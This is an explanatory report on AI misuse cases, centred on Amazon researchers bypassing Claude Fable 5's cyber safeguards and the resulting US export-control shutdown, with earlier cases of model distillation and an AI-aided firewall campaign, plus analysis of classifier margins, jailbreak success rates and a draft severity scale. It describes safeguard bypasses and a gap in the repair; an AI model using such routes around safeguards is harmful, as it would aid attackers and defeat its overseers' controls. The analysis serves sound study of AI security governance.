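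The dates fit the allegation. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model built to reason step by step, in September 2024, and R1 followed four months later. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, but Fortune (2025) noted that the visible answers might have been enough to help train a rival, and that OpenAI could find this difficult to prove. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Scientific American, 2025) reports that DeepSeek attributes R1's abilities to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. That doesn't rule out copying, because R1 could have learned in both ways.

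Microsoft and OpenAI also had an interest in the allegation being true, because DeepSeek's low costs were less of a threat to both companies if R1 depended on OpenAI's work. That interest is a reason to want better evidence, but it doesn't make the allegation false.

OpenAI made a more specific accusation in February 2026, in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. According to Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters, OpenAI told the committee that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, including disguised connections through other companies. OpenAI also argued that a copied model often loses the original's safeguards, which makes misuse in biology or chemistry more likely (Taipei Times, 2026). The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) covered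 the memo together with a warning from Google.

This strengthens the claim that people at DeepSeek tried to access OpenAI's models in ways OpenAI had forbidden, but it doesn't settle where R1's training data came from a year earlier.

The allegation had political effects anyway. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, treated it as established and accused Chinese companies of having "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo in April 2026 about foreign distillation campaigns, singling out China. Yusuf Mahmood, a witness before Moolenaar's committee that month, cited OpenAI's memo when he urged the government to act against such copying.

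### Amazon and the firewall break-ins

Amazon's closest case before June 2026 also involved misuse of AI, but Amazon found it outside its own cloud. On February 20, 2026, its threat intelligence team described a Russian-speaking criminal who had broken into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Companies use these firewalls, made by Fortinet, to control traffic into their networks.

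From January 11 to February 18, the attacker accessed an average of about 15 FortiGate firewalls a day. AWS reports in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) that the attacker used several commercial AI services. AWS saw no evidence that the attacker exploited flaws in the firewalls' software. The victims had left login pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication.

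The important question is uplift, or what AI added to the attacker's abilities. Amazon judged that the attacker had limited technical skill and used AI at every stage, mainly to carry out well-known techniques on a larger scale. This is more worrying than what Microsoft and OpenAI reported in 2024, but a skilled team could have done the same without AI, and the victims could have prevented the attack with better passwords and a second login step.

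The campaign didn't involve AWS's infrastructure, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026) points out. The attacker therefore probably didn't use Claude or any other model through Bedrock, and Amazon can't have relied on Bedrock's customer records to find the campaign. A security company with no cloud business might have made the same discovery.

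### Which findings needed a cloud provider

Some of these discoveries depended on information that only a large provider has. Others needed only skill and a customer account.

| Case | Could an ordinary customer have found it? | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's red-team tests | Many of the jailbreaks, yes | The product teams; later the public, in outline |
| State-linked hackers | No | OpenAI, then the public |
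| Storm-2139 | Only the misuse of its own key | A US court; Microsoft was also preparing criminal referrals |
| Suspected copying of OpenAI's models | No | OpenAI, then the press; OpenAI later went to Congress |
| Firewall break-ins | Only a break-in to its own network | The public |

Being a cloud provider helped Microsoft most with Storm-2139, where it could compare the misuse of several customers' keys. Seeing many accounts probably helped it in the DeepSeek case too, although OpenAI could see the traffic on its own API and later reported accounts it had observed itself. In the case of the state-linked hackers, Microsoft mainly contributed years of work identifying the groups, which OpenAI could not easily have repeated.

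Jailbreaks are different because many outsiders could have thought of the handwritten prompts Microsoft's testers used. A provider's researchers are useful here mainly because they have the time, expertise and tools to try a lot of prompts.

The two cases also reached the government differently. Microsoft went to court over Storm-2139 because it needed an order to seize the website. In the DeepSeek case, Microsoft notified OpenAI, which took its own accusations to Congress more than a year later. Sacks was already repeating the allegation in January 2025, but didn't say who had told him.

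In none of these cases did a provider go to officials about a way past a partner's safeguards, as Amazon did with Fable 5.

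## How Amazon's report on Fable 5 led to a US government order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. By Thursday, Amazon's researchers had found a way to bypass its safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. By Friday night, no customer anywhere could use the model.

Most of the dates are firm, but some of what happened on June 11 and 12 is known only from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

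| Date (Eastern time) | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | Anthropic |
| June 9–11 | Amazon's researchers get past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon tells Anthropic | Anthropic confirms the finding; Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon told Anthropic |
| June 11 | Jassy speaks to Bessent | Unnamed sources |
| June 12, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models | Unnamed sources |
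| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control letter | Anthropic |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Axios |
| June 26 | The government lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both models | Anthropic |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | Anthropic |

### Earlier disputes between Anthropic and the government

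Anthropic and the Pentagon had been disputing contract terms for months. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. In February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. The label barred the armed forces from using Anthropic's models, and defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic was the first American business to receive the label, and it challenged the decision in court.

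Other parts of the government wanted to make peace. In April, while the court case was still going on, Bessent joined a meeting between Amodei and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, adds that officials were preparing a classified contract between Anthropic and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and government cybersecurity.

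A second dispute was about who could use Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had kept from the public and shared through Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 more organisations it trusted, many of them abroad, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 others. Herrera and Nolan take these figures from the Washington Post, which reported that the administration suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. Other news accounts suggested the company was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

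The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over this around the start of June. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had cut the firm off without any such threat (*They screwed us*, 2026). Either way, the firm lost its access before Amazon tested Fable 5.

The Washington Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that's right, Amazon's finding gave officials an opportunity to take a step some of them already wanted. People familiar with the June 12 decision told the New York Times that NSA officials weren't involved in it. Both reports could be true, since the agency could have argued for controls earlier and had no part in the final decision.

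On June 2 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine new models before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order gave officials no formal power to approve a model. This may explain why the two sides disagree about whether the government had accepted Fable 5. Anthropic says it received explicit approval, while administration officials told Axios that the company had failed to honour the order. People briefed on the discussions said the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and found no significant concerns. Officials might not have considered that approval, but Anthropic could reasonably have done so.

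### What happened on June 12

Officials and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday morning. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes and mentioning an unexplained "national security threat." The New York Times reported that the call came at 1:15. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable 5 a threat.

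Anthropic had most of a day to consider pausing the model if talks had been going on since the morning. But if the first warning came at 1:15, it had 90 minutes, until 2:45, to find out what was wrong and decide whether to switch off its main new product.

Anthropic didn't meet the deadline. Its executives told officials that the bypass was simple and that other models could produce the same results. The officials replied that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities.

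On Trump's instructions, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Amodei to say that a letter was coming, according to an unnamed US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). A US official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, which some early reports had attributed to the White House. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would need a licence to make Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available abroad or to anyone who wasn't a US citizen, and warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company didn't comply.

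Anthropic says the letter contained no details of the security concern. Officials had described a possible jailbreak only verbally, though Anthropic had also reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. That evening, Anthropic published a statement objecting to the decision but said it would obey.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Under US export rules, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreign national has exported it, even if that person lives in the United States. This is called a deemed export. A company that makes missile parts can usually comply, because it knows its engineers and can check their citizenship before showing them a design.

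Fable 5 had far too many users for that, and even a verified business account doesn't identify the person typing. If Canadian doctors and Filipino nurses used a hospital's account, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality to comply without cutting off the whole hospital.

Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because foreign nationals living in the United States would still have had access. Anthropic could perhaps have built a system to check users' citizenship, but that would have taken time, and the order applied immediately. The company therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the government had no wish to exclude.

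The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Many of its staff were born abroad, and some of them may have been best placed to repair the safeguards. Chris McGuire, a technology official under President Biden, pointed out that American policy now allowed exports of AI chips to China but kept Canadian green-card holders in the United States from using the best American models.

Lutnick may well have intended a complete shutdown. The official who spoke to Axios said that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal. The account comes from one unnamed official, but it fits the government's request earlier that day that Anthropic withdraw the models altogether. If Lutnick did intend a shutdown, the nationality rule was a way to force one under export law, though the law may not allow that.

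### Competing accounts

Few of the people involved have spoken on the record, and most of those who talked to reporters gave accounts that favored their own side.

| Question | One account | The other account |
|---|---|---|
| Had the government asked Amazon about Fable 5? | Yes (a source familiar with Amazon's discussions) | Jassy raised it himself (two sources familiar with Amazon) |
| How did Amazon tell the government? | Jassy mentioned it on a scheduled call about something else (the same two sources) | Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report (unnamed sources) |
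| Did Anthropic refuse to fix the problem? | Yes (David Sacks, on the record) | No (two sources on Anthropic's side) |
| Had a group linked to China gained access? | The White House suspected so (one unnamed source) | The White House never raised it (an Anthropic spokesperson) |

#### Whether the government had asked

Politico's source said the government had wanted Amazon's feedback on the new model. Nolan (2026) repeated this in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* but wrote that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 at the White House's request or on its own initiative. Four days later, she and Herrera published a more detailed account, in which Jassy raised the finding and White House officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent.

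Both could be true. An official on the scheduled call might have asked Jassy what he thought of Fable 5, or asked for Amazon's assessment after he mentioned the bypass. But Amazon's decision to go to the government needs more explanation if it volunteered the information than if officials asked for it directly.

Amazon's spokesperson gave several outlets the same statement, saying that because Amazon is a large cloud provider, "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel" on security risks, and that it doesn't share the details. This hints that the government asked for Amazon's advice, but *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, a Reuters report carried by Arab News, noted that Amazon did not confirm speaking to officials about Anthropic's models. Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon's researchers had written the report on Fable 5.

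Jassy seems slightly more likely to have raised it himself, because two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he did, and because this version explains how the conversation moved from the White House to the Treasury. It also makes Amazon look less calculating. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched".

#### A passing remark or an urgent warning

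According to Axios's sources, Amazon called officials on Thursday night with a report showing that its researchers had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. That sounds like more than a passing remark, but the two accounts may describe different stages of the same day, with Jassy mentioning the problem on a scheduled call and Amazon sending its findings later. GeekWire cites a Wall Street Journal report that Jassy spoke to Bessent "and others".

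Even if the subject came up by chance, Jassy chose to discuss a partner's product with Treasury Secretary Bessent. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos, largely because he feared attacks on the financial system. Herrera and Nolan think Jassy almost certainly knew about the hostility between Anthropic and the administration, but they couldn't establish whether he expected export controls.

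He reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models. If so, the government responded to a warning about the whole industry with an order against one company. Several officials told the New York Times that a separate Amazon document was misleading, because OpenAI's leading model had the same abilities. Some officials apparently doubted the evidence while their colleagues were defending the order.

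#### What the other companies said

Axios first reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but GeekWire, citing Axios, counts Amazon as one of the five. Neither outlet names the other companies or describes what they told the government.

The other companies may have found their own jailbreaks, or they may have heard about Amazon's and called to share the concern. Five independent findings would have been much better evidence of a serious weakness than five calls about the same jailbreak. On June 12 Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, which suggests the other companies hadn't brought new ones. People familiar with the matter told the New York Times that Jassy's message had the most influence.

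#### Whether Anthropic refused

The accusation that Amodei had refused came from David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as the administration's AI and crypto czar but still advised it. He wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". Sacks said he had spoken to many people inside and outside the administration, so at least part of his account may be second-hand. For months, he had also accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation.

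A source familiar with the administration's thinking similarly told Axios that Anthropic at first said this wasn't a real issue and that it would do nothing. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations said Anthropic was happy to discuss the concerns, and a source close to the company said it never refused to resolve them.

These people could all be describing the same phone calls. Anthropic openly argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that it shouldn't have to recall the model. An official who thought the danger was urgent would have heard that as a refusal. Politico reported that Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

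Anthropic could hardly have produced a proper fix in 90 minutes. It later trained a new safety classifier with the government's help, and the controls stayed in place for 18 days. It might have found a cruder way to block the technique sooner, though that would have blocked more harmless work. But on Friday afternoon its practical choice was probably whether to take Fable 5 down while it worked on the problem, and it chose to keep the model available.

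#### The suspicion about China

The least supported explanation is that someone linked to China had already gained access. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter. Albergotti couldn't establish which organisation was involved, how it gained access, or how the White House found out.

Nolan's summary of the same report adds that the government suspected the group of using the jailbreak Amazon discovered, but the version of Albergotti's article updated on June 13 mentions only access to Mythos. That is a different allegation, because someone with access to Mythos wouldn't need a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The suspicion might be a confused account of the earlier argument over the Korean telecoms company.

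Anthropic bans use of its products in China, and its spokesperson said the White House hadn't mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak or the controls. The government could have kept such a suspicion secret to protect its sources. Still, an anonymous claim with so few details is weak evidence.

#### Whether the Pentagon dispute played a part

Sacks and an unnamed White House official denied that the order had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made their denials harder to accept when he wrote on X the next day that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out.

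His post doesn't show that he influenced the decision. But the earlier quarrels probably left officials less willing to trust Anthropic when it told them the jailbreak was minor. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Officials expected three Anthropic researchers, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, at the Commerce Department the next day, and had also arranged meetings with the CIA and the White House science adviser. The talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

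After that, the talks became more technical and apparently less hostile. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Lutnick and went through the models' behaviour in detail with government specialists. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Amodei had reduced friction by staying out of them, but a source told Axios that he never stepped aside.

The US official who spoke to Axios said Anthropic had come to show that it had already solved the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA found its changes inadequate and asked for more. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have thought the safeguards strong in general and still wanted this gap closed.

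On June 26 Lutnick restored some access to Mythos 5. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he removed the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the controls.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This sequence makes sense because the government could name the organisations allowed to use Mythos 5 and accept responsibility for including their foreign employees. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its safety depended much more on the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had bypassed.

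Four days later Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. He announced on X that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, had evaluated the models' "diversion risks", the chance that they would reach people who shouldn't have them (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The public had been able to use the model for about three days before losing access for more than 18 days.

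Anthropic also made new promises to notify the government when it learns of a significant jailbreak, let officials test the fix, share its reports on attackers with the government before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government research. Lutnick had written on June 26 that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases for the two models, but he gave no details, so outsiders can't tell which of these promises, if any, the government required before lifting the controls.

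The government's interest soon extended beyond Anthropic. Around the time of the order, an administration official had told Axios that other companies' models weren't powerful enough to count as national security threats. Two weeks later, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

### Questions from Congress

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick with questions about the order, including its legal authority, the technical evaluations behind it and the conditions for restoring access (Office of Representative Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). They asked for a reply by June 26.

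In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the controls beforehand and weren't required to (S&P Global, 2026). He also said the controls were based on national security concerns and were a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

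The government imposed the controls without a formal interagency review, but it consulted several agencies before lifting them. The NSA, the Treasury's chief information officer, the national cyber director and the White House science office took part in the technical talks.

Five Democratic senators sent a longer list of questions on August 4, which Senator Mark Warner's office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They accepted that the administration might have been responding to a real danger, but asked how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, and how a company could present technical evidence in its defence. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

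## How serious the finding was, and how a jailbreak's severity can be scored

Amazon's researchers got Claude Fable 5 to help with software flaws in ways that its safeguards were meant, at least in part, to prevent. The danger depends mostly on uplift, which is how much this help added to the tools attackers already had. US officials believed the uplift was large enough to threaten national security, while Anthropic said there was none. They had no agreed scale for judging severity, but Anthropic has since drafted one.

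### What Amazon's report contained

The fullest public description comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source software with publicly catalogued flaws, and on new code in which they had planted flaws.

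This choice of test material limits what the report could show. An attacker gains little from a flaw already in a public catalogue, and a model may reproduce such a flaw from its training data rather than find it. Planted flaws are a better test of skill, but they exist only in the test. If Moussouris's description is complete, the report showed that Fable 5 could help find flaws, but it didn't uncover a new one in software that people use.

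Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which security professionals call a proof of concept. Moussouris describes scripts that test whether a repair works, which took several manual steps to produce. The code and the scripts are probably the same thing, because checking that a flaw is gone often means trying to trigger it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that the model's ability to write a proof of concept seemed to be what alarmed the White House. A proof of concept can show attackers how to exploit a flaw, but it also helps a security team understand what it has to protect.

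Stamos said only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. He also said that nobody could give Fable the entire Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, and have it find all the security bugs, and that Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise.

### Why officials were alarmed

The administration has said little in public about the technical danger. Jassy told officials that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information that could be used in cyberattacks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by GeekWire. A public list of software flaws also contains such information, so the description doesn't show how much Fable 5 added.

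Officials had a better reason to worry about the underlying model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same model, so a way past Fable's safeguards might give users access to Mythos's abilities. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours during a test. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, which reported his remark, adds that several people considered the story exaggerated.

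An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could strengthen its own defences first. Someone with that view might reasonably treat even a small bypass as a warning. Amazon found this one in at most two days, and on June 12 nobody could be sure how much more the technique could do.

But the fact that Mythos's abilities may have been accessible isn't evidence that Amazon reached them. Two weeks after the order, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described the severity as contested. Anthropic had described the government's evidence as merely verbal, while the administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner." Amazon's credibility was a good reason to investigate quickly, but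 it didn't show how serious the problem was, because careful testers also report minor problems.

It is also unclear how far ahead Mythos was. On ExploitGym, a test in which models try to exploit software flaws, Mythos succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks (about 17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (about 13%), according to Resilient Cyber's summary of a survey by an Anthropic employee. On this measure, even someone who removed all of Fable's safeguards would gain only a moderate advantage over a user of GPT-5.5, although the gap could be larger in long, multi-step attacks.

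### Anthropic's tests with weaker models

On June 12 Anthropic said the flaws in the report appeared "relatively simple" and that other public models could find them without any bypass, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. Anthropic published more detail on June 30, after testing models less capable than Fable 5.

| What Fable 5 did in Amazon's report | Models that could do the same, according to Anthropic |
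|---|---|
| Identified the vulnerabilities | "Many" weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
| Demonstrated how to exploit one of them | Every model tested: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

Kimi K2.7 is the most important model on the list. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot, releases the weights, so an American order can't take it away from attackers. Haiku 4.5 matters because it is a small, cheap model that nobody was treating as a national security threat.

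Anthropic says that these models "could" match Fable 5, but doesn't say how many attempts they needed or whether they had hints about where to look. The number of attempts matters because a model that finds a flaw every time is much more useful to an attacker than one that finds it once in fifty tries. Anthropic names Haiku 4.5 only in the exploit test, so it isn't clear whether Haiku could have found the flaws. Anthropic also had a stake in the results, because it badly wanted its product back.

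Still, people with other interests have supported the main result. In a TechCrunch interview, reposted by Emerging Pictures as *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models*, Moussouris said that other models could find the bugs in the paper. She said that models without Fable's guardrails often don't refuse to look for security flaws, so their users don't need a bypass. Several government officials had also told the New York Times that OpenAI's leading model had the same abilities, even though saying so didn't help the administration they worked for.

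Amazon may have found this too, but the evidence is poor. Resilient Cyber's early July issue opens by claiming that Amazon's "own testing" found the same behaviour in every frontier model it tried, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and its own. But the same issue later credits the tests to Anthropic and lists nearly the same models as Anthropic does, so the opening claim is probably a mistake. Moussouris says that Amazon's researchers included Opus in their tests, and Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about every developer's models, so Amazon may well have suspected that the problem was general. Amazon hasn't confirmed that it tested OpenAI's models.

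### What outside experts thought

Moussouris is well qualified to judge the report. She co-wrote the international standards on disclosing vulnerabilities, created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She concluded that the behaviour should never have led to export controls, because defenders need a model that can help them find a flaw, fix it and test the fix.

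Moussouris says on her company's website that help of this kind "is not a guardrail bypass", but she told TechCrunch that the paper's method was "a guardrail bypass technique". These statements are consistent if she means that the researchers got around a refusal, but that Fable 5 shouldn't have refused in the first place. Kahn points out that an attacker could use the same method to look for weaknesses in code. Moussouris doesn't deny this, but she thinks the benefit to defenders is greater.

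Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, was also unimpressed. He told the Wall Street Journal that the report showed Fable finding bugs in at least four programs, but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information."

On Sunday, June 14, Stamos and others published an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the controls. It had more than 40 signatures that evening and about 100 the next day. SC Media later counted 126 signers, including at least 26 current and former heads of security and 21 chief executives. The signers included people from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos, Nvidia and Google, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer.

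The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Kimi could do the kind of code review described in Amazon's report. They said AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year. Later work gives them some support. According to Resilient Cyber, the Prague startup AISLE used widely available models to find 20 of the 23 previously unknown flaws fixed in three successive security releases of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

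Others in the field also criticized the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down Mythos's offensive abilities after earlier presenting them as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded the AI security startup Embroidery, said the letter's statements "contradict each other", and that most defenders would be unable to use Mythos because only Glasswing members had access. Calling a model the best one for defenders is hard to reconcile with saying that it offers attackers nothing special. The signatories could reply that a modest advantage is worth having when a team has thousands of files to check, while an attacker may need only one flaw that any good model can find. But that advantage would also help an attacker with thousands of targets.

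Most of the signatories were also judging a report they hadn't seen.

| Who | Had they read the report? | Their interest | Their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration officials | Some probably had | Defending the order, after months of disputes with Anthropic | A national security threat, though some officials doubted it |
| Anthropic | Yes | Restoring its main product before selling shares | A minor bypass with no unique abilities |
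| Moussouris | Yes | Anthropic chose her as a reviewer | Ordinary defensive work |
| Morris | He described its contents | Runs a security firm | Far from dangerous |
| Stamos and the other signatories | Mostly no | Many use such models at work; Google, where some work, owns part of Anthropic | Not a unique ability |
| Amazon | It wrote the report | Investor, host and competitor | No public view of the severity |

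Moussouris said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. Morris must have seen some of it or heard about it from someone who had. According to Kahn, a source familiar with the administration's thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic had gone to someone officials considered a "radical Democrat". That complaint might explain why her opinion didn't persuade officials, but it doesn't address the code.

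Amazon came closest to taking a position in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, published on June 30. Amy Herzog, who heads security at AWS, wrote that the guardrails' most important purpose was to keep "deep vulnerability research" away from adversaries. She said that Amazon's AI Red Team had helped Anthropic improve Fable's protections and that the new version didn't give adversaries significant new capabilities, but she didn't say whether the old version had.

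The public evidence favours Anthropic on the main question. Two people who knew the report's contents considered it far from dangerous, and the claim that weaker models could do the same has support from inside the government. Officials may have had secret evidence of something worse, but they let Fable 5 return 18 days later with a repair aimed at one technique.

### The safety margin and the new classifier

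Anthropic describes Amazon's technique as a borderline case that only got answers to requests within Fable 5's safety margin, which are probably harmless but which its classifiers block as a precaution. A jailbreak can bypass the classifiers for these requests without producing anything dangerous.

Because attackers are rare, a classifier with a wide margin can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests while wrongly blocking 1% of the others. It would stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Catching the one it missed might mean blocking thousands more programmers.

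After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a more detailed account of what its cyber classifiers are meant to do.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, authorised break-in tests, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
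| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, investigating an attack | Allow, with some false alarms |

The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report fit the low-risk category if Anthropic's replication results are right. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify as low-risk. Anthropic says it blocks automatic exploit generation and lists exploit development as high-risk, so Fable 5 was arguably meant to refuse that request, even though Haiku 4.5 could have answered it. Anthropic also published this list after the dispute, when it already knew how it wanted Amazon's finding to be classified.

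A classifier can't easily apply the distinction either. Whether a flaw is "high-uplift" depends on whether GPT-5.5 or Kimi could find it too, and the classifier can't run the same code through every rival model in real time. It has to estimate uplift from the request and the answer, which is another reason to keep the margin wide.

Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that the output in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. But the classifier also raises more false alarms. Resilient Cyber reports that its author's conversation with Fable 5 was interrupted when he asked for recent literature on jailbreaks.

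Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. The repair did make it worse for defenders, but whether it meaningfully fixed the behaviour is harder to say. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities and demonstrate the same exploit. An attacker who tried Amazon's technique in July might therefore have got much the same help from Opus 4.8. That would be a serious gap in the repair if the help was dangerous, but it matters little if the help was harmless.

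Anthropic is the only source for CAISI's praise of the old and new safeguards, and some later accounts exaggerate it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) says that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic attributes only the general assessment to CAISI. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, its technical opinion gives little support to the order.

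Strong safeguards still fail. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, reports that the UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. Nicola Franco, a researcher at the Italian institute AI4I, ran automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. According to Resilient Cyber, his best method succeeded on 6.1% of them (about 480) with Fable 5, the better-protected model, and 11.5% with Opus 4.8. Amazon's bypass was therefore one of many, and only what it got the model to do could justify singling it out.

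### The draft severity scale

Anthropic is developing its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so the difference between 3 and 4 is much larger than that between 1 and 2.

Whoever assesses a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

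| Axis | Question | What lowers the score | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
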